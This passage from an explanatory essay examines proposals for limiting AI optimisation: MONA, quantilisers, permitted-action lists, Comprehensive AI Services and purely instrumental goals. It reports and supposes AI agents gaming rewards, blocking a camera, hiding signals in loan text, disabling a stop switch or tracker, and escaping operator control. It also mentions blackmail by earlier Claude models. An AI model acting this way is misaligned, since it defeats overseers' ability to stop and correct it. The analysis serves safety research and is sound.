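The third environment was a small grid in which a camera ended the episode when it saw a box fall into a hole. Agents with a longer horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that they could score with both, but a fully myopic agent did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the job well. Even when the approval had a lot of error, the agent could still do the job at some horizon without blocking the camera.

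A longer horizon doesn't always produce the cheating. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction in which they expected ordinarily trained agents to collude across rounds. The agents tried several ways of signalling to each other but settled on honest bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the training setup and consider the result inconclusive.

### Where the protection fails

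The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the resulting score as the approval. The agent went back to hiding nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. The delivery agent's operator could make the same mistake by simulating the rest of each round and approving whichever action led to more deliveries. Disabling the switch would lead to more deliveries in the simulation, so the operator would reward the tampering.

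Farquhar and colleagues rank several sources of approval by how far they depend on outcomes. The safest but most restrictive is an overseer who asks whether the action would help them finish the job themselves. They expect that overseers will often do better to judge how useful an action looks if the agent carries on, without watching what it does next. A prediction market could judge more complicated plans. But traders in the loan task might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it.

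MONA also does not address what a model learned before this training. If blackmail by earlier Claude models came from ordinary text, as Anthropic's researchers think, myopic training would not reinforce it but might not remove it either. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for a model whose developers have given it a "character" with its own goals.

### The cost for long jobs

An overseer can't approve of a good plan that looks bad. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to find such a move, though an agent trained with it can still do better than its teacher. They prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each resulting position, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and that perfect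 approval would make it optimal. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended better monitoring instead of MONA, because the loss of performance outweighed the risks, which were then limited.

An agent's training horizon can be shorter than the jobs it does, so short horizons do not necessarily rule out the agents developers want, which can work for days or weeks. A MONA agent could build a warehouse over several months if the overseer approved of each stage for good reasons. The language-model experiments had only two steps, so they are little evidence that this would work in practice.

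The likely obstacle is the overseer's time. For a job with 2,000 steps, a developer who trains on results needs one check at the end, while a developer who trains on approval needs 2,000 judgements. Larger steps reduce this work, but each step must be small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. Developers could automate the judgements, but the easiest way to make an automatic judge accurate is to train it on how the jobs turned out, which would make the agent's training depend on outcomes again. Short horizons are still possible for long jobs, but they require more oversight and give developers more reason to take this unsafe shortcut.

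### Picking from the best few per cent

Limiting optimisation means the agent stops looking for the best option. Marklund and colleagues' theorem in favour of weak optimisation left open how weak it should be. Jessica Taylor's quantiliser lets the designer set this with a number. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor was a research fellow, summarises her proposal in *New paper* (2015).

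A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that the designers trust, such as what human couriers do. It ranks those actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q*, and chooses randomly among them in proportion to how common they are in the trusted distribution. With *q* = 1, it imitates the couriers. As *q* approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser limited to things couriers sometimes do.

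If *D*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution, the quantiliser's probability *Q*(*a*) is at most *D*(*a*)/*q*, because throwing away all but a fraction *q* of the distribution multiplies the weight of what remains by 1/*q*. Now let *h*(*a*) be the harm that an action does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying by *h*(*a*) and adding up gives

Σ *Q*(*a*) *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) *h*(*a*).

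The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times what the couriers would cause. Suppose one in 10,000 of the couriers' plans includes disabling the tracker that lets the office call the van back. With *q* = 1%, the quantiliser chooses one of these plans at most one time in 100, and that often only if they all rank in the best 1%. A maximiser would always choose such a plan if it ranked first.

The main advantage is that the designers don't need to know what the harm is or write it into the utility function. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee has higher expected utility. Any such strategy can't give an action a probability above *D*(*a*)/*q*, because that action might be the harmful one, so it maximises expected utility by giving the highest-utility actions as much probability as this limit allows.

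### What the bound assumes

The guarantee depends on how rare harmful plans are in the baseline. If one plan in 50 were harmful, the bound for *q* = 1% would be 2, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1.

The quantiliser's guarantee is also weak when ordinary actions do a lot of good and a lot of harm. Suppose half the couriers' plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The couriers look safe because these effects cancel on average, but the quantiliser might choose only from the harmful half. The bound still holds if harm is counted separately, but the baseline harm is then 50, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the condition exactly. Suppose the designers left out a part of the true reward that can only subtract. If it subtracts at most *k*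 on average from the demonstrations, it subtracts at most *k*/*q* on average from the quantiliser's result. If the missing part can add or subtract without limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

Repeated choices weaken the protection too. At one chance in 100 per day, the delivery agent could have a 63% chance of disabling its tracker at least once in 100 days, compared with about 1% for a courier. The expected number of incidents is still within 100 times the baseline, but that limit can fail when a harm requires a combination of choices. Suppose that escaping the operator's control requires cutting a wire in the morning and removing a backup radio in the afternoon. If couriers do each on one day in 1,000, independently, they do both on one day in a million. An agent that quantilises each choice separately at 1% might do each on one day in ten, and therefore both on one day in 100,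 which is 10,000 times the baseline.

Quantilising whole plans restores the factor of 100 but reduces performance. Suppose a job has 100 choices whose values add up, each varying independently along a normal curve. Taking the best 1% of whole plans then improves the total only a tenth as much as taking the best 1% at every choice, because even an excellent plan contains many ordinary choices.

### Quantilisers in practice

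Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so the agent that maximised the reward leaned over and fell. Quantilisers did better on the true reward than maximisers in all three tasks. However, none of them beat simple imitation of the human demonstrations except in the hopping task, where only the quantiliser with *q* = 1% was clearly better. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a pinball game, the only task that met the condition for the guarantee. Carey nevertheless writes in the abstract that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

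Part of the difficulty is that there is little data to learn from. The pinball set had 380 recorded games, so the best 1% is about four games. A designer with a good imitation model could instead draw 100 plans from it and carry out the one with the highest score. A harmful plan can be carried out only if it is among the 100 drawn, so the chance of this is again at most 100 times the baseline. A very small *q* requires drawing a very large number of plans, and any error in the imitation model changes the baseline. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant called training a quantiliser an open problem.

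Instrumental goals could return by delegation, since an agent that only has to do well enough might build a maximiser to do the job. According to MIRI, a quantiliser avoids this if such delegation is very unlikely under its trusted distribution. That is less reassuring when the distribution comes from engineers, who often hand problems to optimisation software. A quantiliser based on human couriers will also copy their habits of charging their vans and asking for better ones, because these habits work. The bound limits the harm this does, but the agent still has the instrumental goals.

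### Permitted and prohibited actions

A designer can also restrict the agent's actions without changing its search. Prohibiting specific actions leaves all others available, so the delivery agent barred from disabling its switch could still hide the signal. Listing the permitted actions instead blocks everything else. If the agent may only drive on listed roads, scan parcels, hand them over, recharge at the depot and message customers, it can't disable the switch, cover the receiver or build a helper, even if nobody has thought of them.

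A permitted list also blocks useful actions that nobody has thought of. If a road closes and the detour isn't on the list, the agent waits. This gives it a reason to seek a longer list, which it could do by reporting every delay and omitting the days when the list was adequate.

Farquhar and colleagues think both kinds of limit make sense when people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to reach any given outcome. Their examples are an agent that manages a data centre's workload freely within a safe range and one that uses a computer but can't permanently delete files. They expect the safe range to be hard to define for a general-purpose agent.

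One reason a list of permitted actions can fail is that an agent can combine them. With 20 permitted actions and ten steps, there are about ten trillion possible sequences, too many for a reviewer to check even if each action has been checked. The delivery agent might reach the tunnel by permitted roads, or message a customer and ask him to hold a metal tray over the receiver. Some single permissions are also too broad. An agent that may run any program or send any message can do most of what a list of prohibited actions would try to prevent, so the value of a permitted list depends on how narrow its entries are.

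### Services in place of one agent

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) applies such limits to the whole organisation of advanced AI. It proposes Comprehensive AI Services, in which many systems each perform a task, and one of those tasks is developing new services. Together, the systems could be as capable as a single general agent without being one. The LessWrong forum entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes agents as products that this technology can supply, not as its centre.

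The limits apply to a task's purpose, the scope of its actions, its resources and its side effects. One system might run cancer experiments in a particular laboratory while another writes up the results. Neither system's knowledge needs to be limited. Drexler points out that a translation system can draw on very broad knowledge and still only translate. He leaves open how many other tasks are like this, and warns that the same knowledge in an autonomous company with unlimited permission to maximise profit could be enormously risky.

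In the parcel business, a route service would plan only today's round. It would have no later deliveries to protect, and so no reason to interfere with the switch. This is less convenient for the business, because somebody has to divide up the work, and a problem that falls between two services may be handled by neither. Drexler replies that people can set objectives and monitor results from outside the development process, so this oversight need not slow basic research. He accepts that real-world applications raise different concerns.

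The main objection is that a combination of services may plan further ahead than any of its parts. A short program can send a plan from one service to another that carries it out, then return the results to the first service for a new plan. The program is then an agent with whatever time horizon its author chose.

This can also happen without any system planning it. Suppose the business tries several versions of the route service and each month keeps the one with the most deliveries. If one version favours roads with poor reception, the operator's stop signal fails more often, so that version completes more rounds and the business keeps it. Each version still plans for a single day, but the selection has a horizon of a month. MONA has the same weakness when approval is based on outcomes.

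Drexler argues that a system of agents need not maximise a single utility function, and that competing systems can check each other because collusion among them is easy to disrupt. That would help against services that collude, but in the route example none do, so a check would have to compare which versions survive with how often the stop signal gets through. Drexler acknowledges that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in such systems need more study.

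### Goals that leave room for other plans

A service does one part of a larger plan, and to do it well, it must not ruin the other parts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, think a safer kind of goal could be based on this requirement.

They imagine a baker who cares about nothing except making one chocolate cake. He doesn't mind if the oven melts once the cake is out. But if he has to go out for cocoa first, he doesn't want the oven to melt while he is away, or to break the eggs on his way to the door. Fetching cocoa is an instrumental goal, so it comes with limits that the final goal lacks.

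A chef making a cake faces more limits when she works in a restaurant whose chefs all want it to succeed. She doesn't know what the next customers will order, so she avoids wasting anything that other dishes might need. She also puts the eggs where her colleagues will look for them, so that they don't lose time searching. Clean plates and counter space are useful for almost every dish, so a chef who wants the cake for the restaurant's sake keeps them available to everyone, whereas one whose final goal is the cake would grab them. On this view, instrumental convergence makes the first chef more cooperative.

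Wentworth and Lorell then suggest leaving out the final goal. A mind needs to handle instrumental goals anyway, so perhaps all its goals could be instrumental. Such a mind would do its tasks while avoiding interference with the resources that most plans need, whoever the plans belong to. Wentworth and Lorell hope that it would also be predictable and open about its actions, and so corrigible in much of the sense that Soares and colleagues wanted.

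Commenters on the post objected that the chefs cooperate because they share an employer. One predicted that the proposed mind would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason for it to respect agents with other goals. Someone defending the proposal replied that the mind would do this only if it didn't obstruct other plans, and would leave the batteries available for those plans. This would answer the objection if the mind had these limits, but it doesn't explain why the mind would apply them to agents with other goals. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that a chef devoted to the restaurant might happily inconvenience a taxi driver in another city.

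To build such a system, designers would first need a mathematical description of the limits. One commenter suggested that a single planner with too many decisions to consider at once could give each resource a price that reflects what other tasks would lose without it, and let each task buy only what it needs. Another pointed out that stable prices may not exist when the demand for one thing depends on who else has it. The designers would also have to decide whose plans count. If the operator's plans count, the delivery agent should keep the switch working, because being able to stop the van would help with many things the operator might want. But if the agent's own unfinished round counts equally, the agent also has a reason not to keep the switch working.

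Wentworth and Lorell propose training many copies of a system to work together on shared problems, and seeing what they learn. But loyalty to one's own team would usually earn the same reward in this training as consideration for others' plans in general, so the system could learn either, much as the CoinRun agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of seeking the coin.

Even a system that learned the right limits would protect only what is useful for many plans. People also value things that are useful for hardly any plans, such as a particular old tree. In the toy world of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the people wanted their row to read 101. A system that avoided using up their energy could still change that pattern, because almost nobody else's plans depend on it.
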